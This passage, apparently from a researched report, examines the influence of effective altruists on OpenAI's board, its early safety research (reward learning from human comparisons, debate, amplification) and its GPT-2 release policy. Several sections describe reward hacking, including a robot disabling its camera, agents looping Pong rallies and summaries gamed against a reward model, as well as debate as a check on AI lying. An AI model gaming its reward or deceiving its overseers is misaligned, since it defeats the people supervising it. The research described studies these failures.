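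The three-year grant ended around March 2020, but Karnofsky stayed on the board until sometime in 2021. He reportedly cited a possible conflict of interest when he left, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic.

Helen Toner joined the board in 2021 (Fortune, 2023). Because she had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, people have supposed that Karnofsky picked her to succeed him. This is plausible, but no public document shows it, and he would have needed a majority of the directors to agree.

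Nobody has said publicly who proposed McCauley, though some people in the forum debates assume that he chose her too. She joined the board in 2018, three years before he left, so she was not his replacement. Altman recruited at least one director, Zilis, who testified that he invited her, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

### The conflict of interest

When Karnofsky backed Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, he shared a house with two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Both men were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and were among the people he would naturally have asked whether OpenAI's safety work deserved the money.

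Critics on the forums add that both Amodeis became vice presidents after the grant. No public evidence links their promotions to the grant, and Dario was already a leading researcher.

Open Philanthropy's defenders point out that it disclosed all these relationships when it announced the grant. This is a good answer to any charge of concealment, because critics have relied on that disclosure ever since. Karnofsky also took no pay from OpenAI. In 2017 the field was so small that almost anyone able to judge OpenAI's safety research probably knew the people doing it.

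Disclosure lets outsiders know that a judgement may be biased, but it doesn't give them an unbiased one. A stricter funder would have asked Karnofsky to leave the decision to others. One forum commenter, comparing Open Philanthropy with other foundations, wrote that it considered conflicts of interest internally but did not require staff who had them to withdraw. It is unclear whether anyone without such conflicts reviewed the case for this grant.

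The disclosure also went out of date. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of its earlier notices, saying that some had intruded on people's privacy. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei that year, and in 2018 she took a job at OpenAI. He sat on OpenAI's board until she left in late 2020, and Open Philanthropy was funding OpenAI for much of that time. The March 2017 announcement came before she was hired, and nobody in the debate has pointed to a later notice that disclosed the overlap.

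Under OpenAI's bylaws, a deal with another organisation that a director helped to run could stand if the disinterested directors knew the facts and approved it, or if it was fair to OpenAI. A $30 million gift would easily pass that test, because the giver bore the risk of a bad decision. Setting pay was more delicate. Dario Amodei earned $384,167 as research director in 2018. According to the notes to that year's filing, a committee of disinterested directors set the pay of officers and key employees. If OpenAI applied the rule to him, Karnofsky had no part in the decision, but the notes don't list the committee's members.

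The most serious difficulty was that Karnofsky had taken on oversight of OpenAI's safety work, and in mid-2017 the whole technical safety team was Amodei and Christiano, the two men he lived with. He was probably better informed about their research than any other outside director would have been, but he was badly placed to tell the board if it was not good enough.

### Whether "an EA organization" gained a seat

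After the board dismissed Altman in 2023, effective altruists argued about how much responsibility their movement bore for the board. One forum contributor thought it accurate to say that "an EA organization got a board seat at OpenAI". He cited two posts about GiveWell, which Open Philanthropy grew out of. In the first, from 2013, GiveWell called itself proud to belong to the new movement, and in the second, from 2015, Karnofsky wrote that he thought of GiveWell as an effective altruist organisation. But the contributor also noted that most of the press articles he checked had described GiveWell's work without mentioning effective altruism, and that Karnofsky had added that the term was open to several interpretations.

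It is fair to describe Open Philanthropy as effective altruist in 2017, since its leader had accepted that label for its parent organisation two years earlier. Saying that it "got a board seat" is less precise, because the seat belonged to Karnofsky personally, his legal duties as a director were to OpenAI, and the other directors could remove him.

The label also doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted Karnofsky. The same contributor guessed that Karnofsky's and Moskovitz's reputations, Open Philanthropy's money, and respect for the movement among people at OpenAI all mattered. Altman's 2015 list is better evidence for the money and the reputations than for respect for the movement, because it puts Moskovitz beside Gates and Omidyar, two other very rich philanthropists who aren't known as effective altruists. If Gates had offered $30 million on the same terms, OpenAI might well have given his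 foundation a seat.

### What the seat changed

Only one attempt by Karnofsky to influence a major decision is known. In the summer of 2017 Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were negotiating over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, or adding one to it. On 22 September Zilis wrote to Musk about a conversation with Altman. She said that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered a substantially larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million, though Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed.

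This is third-hand evidence, since Musk was reading Zilis's summary of Altman's account of Karnofsky. But Altman and Zilis had no obvious reason to invent it, and it fits the purpose of the seat because it describes a director with special responsibility for governance objecting to a change in governance and offering money to prevent it.

His objection probably did not decide the matter. Two days earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and Musk broke off the talks within minutes. On the morning of the 22nd, before passing on the news about Karnofsky, Zilis told Musk that both men were willing to continue with the nonprofit. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* also blames the collapse of the talks on Musk's demand for control. OpenAI has an interest in that version because it has been Musk's opponent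 in court, but the emails from the time support it.

Karnofsky's offer could still have made the nonprofit look easier to fund. According to OpenAI's account, Brockman and Sutskever were open to keeping it if it could raise enough, and $100 million was more than three times the original grant. The money never came. The nonprofit received only $86 million from all donors from 2018 through 2020. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was still on the board.

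The emails also suggest that Karnofsky's board seat gave him little influence with the founders. The founders discussed at length who should control OpenAI and who should choose its future directors, but did not copy in Karnofsky, who was a director or about to become one. In January 2018 Musk called the board situation "very weak" and wanted "highly credible people" to join, and Brockman replied with a list of candidates. Lawyers selected these emails for a lawsuit about Musk, so the selection may well leave out conversations in which Karnofsky mattered more.

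Safety staff also raised objections, according to the same evidence. In January 2018 OpenAI was considering an initial coin offering, which would have raised money by selling a new cryptocurrency. Altman wrote that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about it and its possible unintended effects, and that he wanted to consult everyone before going ahead. OpenAI dropped the plan soon afterwards. Musk had refused to support it because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and Brockman said the founders had also been turning against it, so the safety team was at most one influence among several.

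The next month Musk told the staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Josh Achiam of the safety team testified that he challenged Musk in front of the whole company, because racing to build AGI seemed reckless, and that Musk called him a jackass. At the next meeting Dario Amodei gave Achiam a golden trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam has no known tie to effective altruism, and neither episode depended on having an ally on the board.

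On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, so the trial did not settle what the early board had done. No minutes or voting records have surfaced that show what Karnofsky argued for or whether he changed the outcome. Board members often persuade managers before a vote, so the lack of a recorded victory is weak evidence that he had no influence. But those who credit the seat with particular safety decisions have not yet named any.

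Karnofsky hasn't named one either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had been important and had brought benefits. His overall verdict is garbled in the transcript quoted in the forum debate, where he appears to deny that this was among Open Philanthropy's better grants and then adds "not one of the worse ones". He probably meant that it was one of the better ones, since he defends it in the rest of his answer, though one reader took him to be very uncertain.

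If Karnofsky did help Toner onto the board, the seat may have had its largest effect after he left. Toner and McCauley were among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, though they needed other directors' votes to do it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, sent it to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and thought they should dismiss Altman. He says he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, and that he thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced.

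Toner's testimony suggests that a board seat could be of little use. She said the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. A director's right to inspect records doesn't help much if she doesn't know there is something to look for. Karnofsky was probably better placed to know what was happening between 2017 and 2020, because his wife, his brother-in-law and his former housemate Christiano all worked at OpenAI.

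## Did the cohort set the technical safety agenda?

OpenAI's safety researchers left a fuller record than its early board did, because they published their work. Between 2016 and 2020 Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote six papers. The first listed safety problems, and the last described a way to train language models on people's judgements. They and their colleagues chose problems that safety researchers still work on, but the basic idea behind their best-known method was several years old when they took it up.

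### Five problems and a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways in which a machine-learning system could cause an accident, meaning harm that its designers did not intend. Three of the six co-authors worked at Google Brain and only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer, so it was not really an OpenAI paper, although Christiano did a small part of his work on it there as a contractor.

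"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's designer might give it the wrong objective. If she rewards it only for finishing the job, it may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. If she rewards it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera, which is called reward hacking. She may also know what she wants but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is doing it. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to inspect everything it picks up. Amodei and colleagues called this problem scalable oversight.

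The other two problems arise when a system is learning and when its surroundings change. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques must not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, so it needs a safe way to explore. Methods that were harmless in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor, a problem known as distributional shift.

None of this requires a machine smarter than people. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with a badly specified goal, could become speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents productively without doing so. They wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they suggested experiments. In one, a researcher could show a system its reward in only a tenth of its practice runs and measure how much more slowly it learned. They also expected the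 same problems to matter more as AI took on more important work, so the list could be useful to people worried about extinction as well as those worried about factory robots.

The paper connected two groups, as its acknowledgements show. Amodei and colleagues thanked Holden Karnofsky, Daniel Dewey and Toby Ord for discussions. They also thanked Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow, two prominent machine-learning researchers whom this report has not so far linked to effective altruism.

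Researchers were still using the list in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses it, along with the cleaning robot example, to introduce the accidents that AI systems might cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a commonly cited taxonomy, but matches three of the problems to real cases to find what the definitions leave out. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* summarises, had already broadened the subject by adding monitoring and the safety of the wider setting in which people use a system, including its cybersecurity.

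### Learning from comparisons

OpenAI's team turned first to scalable oversight. The 2016 paper had suggested Atari video games and robot movement as tests of whether a system could learn from a small number of human evaluations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried both in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

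Almost nobody could write a formula for a good backflip, but most people know one when they see it. The method uses that ability:

1. A simulated robot moves about, more or less at random to begin with, and the software cuts clips of one or two seconds from its attempts.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward model learns to score each moment of a clip, so that the clips people prefer get higher totals.
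4. The robot practises by trial and error, trying to earn a high score from the reward model.
5. Its new attempts supply new clips, and the whole process continues.

The third step needs a rule that turns scores into predictions. If R(A) is the total score of clip A and R(B) the total score of clip B, the reward model's prediction is:

P(person prefers A to B) = exp R(A) ÷ [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

Suppose clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 is about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. Chess ratings work similarly, since the predicted odds that one player beats another depend on the gap between their ratings.

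Training then penalizes the prediction by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the scores barely change. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which lowers the predicted chance of A from 73% to about 71% and keeps one careless click from having too much effect.

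The simulated robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers themselves made in less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, the system did nearly as well with 700 comparisons as with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system made substantial progress on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

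Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further, because labour already cost about as much as computing.

They also found a case of reward hacking in their own system. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the reward model learned only part of what counts as good play. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

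### Supervising systems more able than their supervisors

Comparing answers stops working when the person cannot tell which one is better. Anyone can judge two backflips, but judging two economic policies might take ten years. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers proposed two ways for people to use AI systems to help them supervise other AI systems.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, recommends Alaska, and the other, Bob, recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one system can say nothing more to change the judge's mind, and training rewards the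 winner at the loser's expense.

The judge never has to consider every destination. If Alice names a poor one, Bob can win by naming a better one, so her safest opening is to name the best place she knows. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is false, the same training could produce models that lie very persuasively.

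"AI Safety via Debate" supported its proposal with an analogy from the theory of computation. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. They then split that half in the same way. After twenty halvings they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Without the debate, the judge would have to check over a million numbers.

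More generally, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class of problems that need a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The result assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to solve everything in the class.

One experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two computer players saw the whole image and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, a small neural network. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

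| Pixels the judge sees | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins when the liar can change digits | Honest player's wins when the liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column has the headline results, but the column before it is fairer to compare with random pixels, because in both cases the judge chose among all ten digits. Honesty had a smaller advantage there. The experiment used no human judge and no language, so it is weak evidence about whether people would see through a fluent lie. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. They found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they played only informally.

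The other proposal, iterated amplification, breaks a hard question into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates it with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. A planner cannot tell at a glance which is better, so she asks several copies of an AI assistant smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. After weighing their answers, she should reach a slightly better decision than one copy would have reached alone. Training then teaches the assistant to give, in one step, the answer that she and the copies reached together. Copies of the improved assistant help her answer slightly harder questions, which the assistant learns to answer in turn.

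After many rounds, if nothing goes wrong, the assistant should answer roughly as an enormous team of planners would. It should also have picked up the planner's values, because she decides how to weigh longer bus waits against higher taxes.

The process resembles AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero searches ahead to find better moves than it would choose without searching, then learns to choose those moves without the search. But the rules of Go determine who won, while only the planner's judgement determines which transport system is best.

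Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A simple program took the planner's place and broke up the questions. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, while the other system needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment did not test the main uncertainty, which was whether people can divide a messy real problem into parts that an assistant can handle separately.

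Both proposals assume that people can judge well when they have help. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell argued that researchers could test this assumption only by experimenting on people, because the uncertainties concern human reasoning, emotion and bias. They didn't have to wait for AI systems that could debate in ordinary language, because people could play the systems' parts. Irving and Askell said OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. The paper came out on 19 February. Askell's talk on it for EA Global, the movement's conference series, is dated 4 March, so effective altruists heard about the jobs early.

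### From robots to language

Debate and amplification both need systems that can communicate with people, and by 2019 OpenAI had a language model good enough to start with. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method from the backflip experiment to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. People read four possible continuations of a text and chose the best.

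Language brought a new difficulty. A model that pursues reward alone may start to write nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

adjusted reward = reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability)

The probabilities are the ones the new and original models give to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For summaries of news articles, they set β at 0.1. If training had made a summary 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty would be 0.1 × 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), or 0.69. A summary that the reward model scored only slightly higher than the alternatives would not be worth such a large change.

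Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style. People preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Summaries went less well, even with 60,000 comparisons. The models became "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the summaries of Reddit posts to ones written by humans 96% of the time, but they also slightly preferred a post's first three sentences to the model's summary.

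Ziegler and colleagues thought that some labellers had mainly checked whether a summary copied the text, because this was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The model had learned the labellers' preferences, which were not quite the same as the researchers'. On a sample of Reddit summaries, a researcher and a labeller chose the same one out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 25% for random guessing.

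A programming mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model kept writing fluent English but was trained to produce whatever people would rate lowest. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the mistake only afterwards.

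The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), dealt mainly with the quality of the labels. The researchers trained the labellers more carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected the comparisons in large batches, so that they could catch mistakes before using the data. They gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on the better of two summaries 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

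This time the results were good. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback, it was about 65%, even after adjusting for its longer summaries. The models trained with feedback also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news.

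Reward hacking was still a problem. When Stiennon and colleagues trained models increasingly hard against an early reward model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, and eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. The work also took much more labour and computing than teaching a robot to do backflips. Labelling took thousands of hours, and the final stage of training the larger model used about 320 GPU-days, or one specialised chip running for almost a year.

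Stiennon and colleagues said longer-term concerns partly motivated their work. A made-up fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little harm, but they expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous.

### Where the ideas came from

The table shows how many of the seven papers' co-authors had strong ties to effective altruism. The figures are minimums because several co-authors' ties are not established.

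| Paper | Subject | Known strong ties |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Five safety problems | 2 of 6: Amodei, Christiano |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Learning from comparisons | 2 of 6: Amodei, Christiano |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Debate | 2 of 3: Amodei, Christiano |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Amplification | 2 of 3: Amodei, Christiano |
| Irving and Askell, 2019 | Experiments on human judges | 1 of 2: Askell |
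| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Feedback for language models | 3 of 8: Amodei, Christiano, Ziegler |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Feedback for summaries | 3 of 9: Amodei, Christiano, Ziegler |

People with strong ties fill 15 of the 37 places, or 41%, close to the estimate of two in five for all OpenAI safety staff. But Amodei and Christiano account for 12 of the 15, so if the network influenced this research, it did so mostly through them.

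Christiano had the clearest ideas of his own before he joined. *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote, draws heavily on an informal essay from his blog, *AI Control*, in its discussion of scalable oversight. The essay describes a system that sees its reward only occasionally and has to learn to predict it the rest of the time, which is close to the plan of the 2017 experiments. Amplification also grew out of his earlier writing. In the notes to *alba*, his code for a related scheme, he called the system theoretical and admitted that it had "a number of deal-breaking problems". Debate also traces back to his work, since Irving and colleagues say they found it while trying to understand amplification better.

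The network also gave Irving and his colleagues people to discuss their ideas with. They thanked participants in a strategy retreat that the Future of Humanity Institute ran in January 2018, four months before the paper appeared. Michael Page of the policy staff was among those who tried out debates between people. But Schulman and another colleague, Harri Edwards, gave the detailed comments that changed the paper's structure, so discussion of the idea was not limited to the network.

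Learning from comparisons predates OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their algorithm followed "the same basic approach" as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and the formula it used to predict preferences dates from 1952. Akrour's group had worked on simple problems with at most four movements to control and with features chosen by hand. They had also asked people to compare whole attempts, while the 2017 team used short clips. The 2017 team's achievement was to make the approach work with large neural networks and dozens of movements, at a price other laboratories could afford.

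DeepMind was an equal partner in that work. Half of the 2017 co-authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked there. In 2018 Leike, Legg and others published their own plan for aligning AI systems by learning rewards from people. Ziegler and colleagues cite it alongside debate and amplification as a third way to supervise very capable systems. It is hard to credit effective altruists at OpenAI with the whole agenda when a competing laboratory was developing much the same one.

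Other researchers were close behind on language too. Böhm and colleagues trained a summarising system on human ratings at about the same time as Ziegler and colleagues, and Ziegler's team acknowledged that the Böhm study examined the resulting system in more detail. Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty for drifting from the original model from Jaques and colleagues, who had also trained dialogue systems on human preferences. Someone would probably have trained large language models on human feedback within a few years even if Amodei and Christiano had stayed in physics and theoretical computer science.

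The case for the cohort's influence is stronger for debate and amplification. A company that wanted better summaries in 2018 had little reason to fund research on judging answers that no human could check. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei argued that amplification would let AI do new kinds of work and might prevent harm from powerful systems that pursue a poor substitute for what people want, a danger for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The first reason could have appealed to any laboratory. Effective altruists had been discussing the second for years, although people outside the movement had also read Bostrom's book.

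That concern may also have affected the order of the work. Ziegler and colleagues saw training language models on human feedback as a step towards debate and amplification. They also said it mattered for making models more capable, a reason that alone might have persuaded a company to fund it. Whether the work helped capabilities more than safety is a separate dispute.

### Uptake inside OpenAI

People outside the known cohort also contributed. Alec Radford, lead author on the papers about OpenAI's first GPT models, co-wrote both language papers. Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Chelsea Voss, whose ties to effective altruism are not established, were among the main contributors to the 2020 paper. Staff who worked on GPT-3 trained and evaluated the models that paper started from. Schulman had developed, with others, the two algorithms used for trial-and-error learning, one in the 2017 robotics experiments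 and the other in both language papers.

This is decent evidence that safety research was not isolated from the rest of the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that other staff had adopted the agenda as their own, because the 2020 paper was a project of Christiano's Reflection team, and people who join a team usually work on what its leader has chosen. Stronger evidence would be another OpenAI team using human feedback on its own initiative before Christiano left, but the papers record no such case.

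These papers mostly leave work on present harms to others. *Concrete Problems* lists privacy, fairness and misuse as related subjects of "urgency and great promise" but proposes no experiments on them. Irving and colleagues thought debate might apply to questions of fairness and bias. Stiennon and colleagues went furthest, warning that their models could produce biased or offensive summaries and recommending that people from affected groups help to define good behaviour and work as labellers. These passages suggest that the researchers were not indifferent to present harms. But none of the seven papers has such a harm as its main subject, which is roughly what one would expect from Hao's argument about a narrow circle.

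### The disagreement with MIRI

Effective altruists and their allies did not agree on a technical agenda, and MIRI pursued a very different one. In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with studying some of the same problems "at a more philosophical level", but wrote that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. They said much the same of the Future of Humanity Institute.

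The difference is clearest where both groups cared about the same failure. MIRI had studied "wireheading", in which a system gets hold of its own reward signal and stops doing its task. Researchers can analyse this mathematically by asking what an ideal reasoner would do if it could rewrite its own goal. Amodei and colleagues instead suggested building a simulated system that could distort what it sees, like a cleaning robot that can paint a spotless floor on its camera lens, and then looking for training methods that would make it do its task anyway.

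MIRI also criticised the OpenAI work directly. On 19 May 2018, about two weeks after the debate paper, it published a critique of Christiano's approach to alignment, including amplification, with his replies inserted between the paragraphs (MIRI 2018). An effective altruist who wanted to work on AI safety that spring could therefore have taken either side. When Daniel Ziegler chose OpenAI over MIRI that year, he was also choosing between two theories of how to make AI safe. At MIRI, his tie to effective altruism would have been just as strong, but he probably would not have spent a year training GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts.

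So membership of the network cannot explain the form OpenAI's research took. The views of Amodei and Christiano explain it better. Both thought the way to make advanced AI safe was to start with the systems laboratories were already building, and OpenAI gave them the staff and computers to try.

### The methods since 2020

By 2023, learning from human comparisons was standard enough that researchers were trying to simplify it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable, and offers a method that keeps the human comparisons but trains the language model on them directly, without the trial-and-error stage.

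Debate is still a research proposal, and Irving has continued to develop it. The 2018 paper acknowledged that its method for checking long computations failed when chance played a part, because a dishonest debater could choose convenient "random" events one at a time. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions that handle chance and do not require the honest side to do an impossible amount of computing. Irving and three colleagues sketched how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), and he also co-wrote *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Others now work on debate too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites the 2018 debate and amplification papers, and its title suggests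 that telling the truth may not be enough to win.

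## Did the cohort change how OpenAI published and governed itself?

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders promised to encourage their researchers to publish. OpenAI then hired policy staff from the circle around the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and published a Charter that promised, under certain conditions, to help a rival build AGI. In February 2019 it withheld a language model because people might misuse it.

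The policy staff and their friends at the institutes also wrote papers on how AI companies should behave. A company can pay for such papers and ignore them, so OpenAI's later conduct is a better test of the cohort's influence.

### The advice on openness

In February 2017, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met at a workshop in Oxford. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how attackers could use AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its examples included automated scam emails aimed at particular victims, consumer drones turned into weapons, and doctored videos used as propaganda.

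The table counts the 26 authors by institution, placing each author once.

| Institution | Authors |
|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 7 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| Center for a New American Security | 2 |
| Endgame, a cybersecurity company | 2 |
| Eight others, including Open Philanthropy and the Electronic Frontier Foundation | 1 each |

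Twelve of the 26 authors (46%) came from the two existential-risk institutes and Open Philanthropy. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Miles Brundage, then at FHI, first, Clark third and Amodei last. So the paper was mainly the institutes' work, with real help from Clark at OpenAI.

Machine-learning researchers at the time published nearly everything, often with their code. Brundage and colleagues thought this had clear benefits but also gave attackers better tools, so they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result. They suggested studying several ways to do this. A laboratory could assess the risk of misuse before publishing. It could let customers use a system without seeing how it works, or share some results only with organisations that met certain standards, such as good security.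 It could also borrow from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often keep it secret until the developer has had a chance to fix it.

They recommended none of these outright. They also warned that a company might use fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when it wanted to protect itself from competitors, and said that anyone who published less should publicly explain why.

The report was not binding, but Clark repeated its message in testimony to Congress two months later. He said developers should "think twice before releasing something that can be trivially repurposed" for harm, and should look at their own work as an attacker would.

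### The Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Clark supplied a copy with the same testimony and said the Charter governed how OpenAI approached its mission.

The Charter's most unusual promise was that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

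If a rival had told OpenAI in 2019 that it had a 60% chance of building AGI by 2021, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to believe the estimate, whether the rival's values were good enough, and what assisting it would involve. OpenAI could have followed the exact wording of the promise for decades without ever finding a rival that qualified.

In its Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research but would make sharing work on safety, policy and standards more important.

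The OpenAI Charter lists no authors. OpenAI said only that it had refined the strategy over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organization. Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe had not yet joined, so any contribution from them would have come from outside. Amodei, Paul Christiano, Page and Clark were already on the staff, and Holden Karnofsky sat on the board. Any of them could have helped write it, but there is no public evidence of who did.

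The Charter's promise about races closely resembles earlier work at FHI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of teams racing to develop AI. In the model, a team takes more risks when a competitor is close behind and when it would hate to see that competitor win. A promise to help the leader would reduce both pressures. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) later drew on this model and quoted the Charter's promise in the same discussion. That connects the two ideas but doesn't show that whoever drafted the Charter had the model in mind.

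The institutes had less influence on the rest of the Charter. Its commitment to benefit everyone resembles a principle in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but OpenAI's founders had announced much the same goal in 2015. The founders had also discussed publishing less. In January 2016, six months before Amodei arrived, Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI later released the email. So the cohort cannot have introduced the idea of secrecy, though it may have supplied better reasons and procedures for it.

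### GPT-2

Ten months after the Charter appeared, OpenAI had a chance to apply these ideas when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could write several coherent paragraphs. Citing "concerns about malicious applications", OpenAI released only a much smaller version, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". It said it would discuss the strategy again in six months.

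The full model followed in November, after two intermediate versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI seems to have worked out this schedule as it went. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release" only in May. Staged release means publishing successively larger versions of a model while watching for misuse.

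OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the full model before releasing it to the public. A group at Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon studied its biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how easily software could detect its output.

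In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or misuse of the August version could still change this plan.

The staged release did produce information that OpenAI used. Readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger, which made OpenAI more willing to do it.

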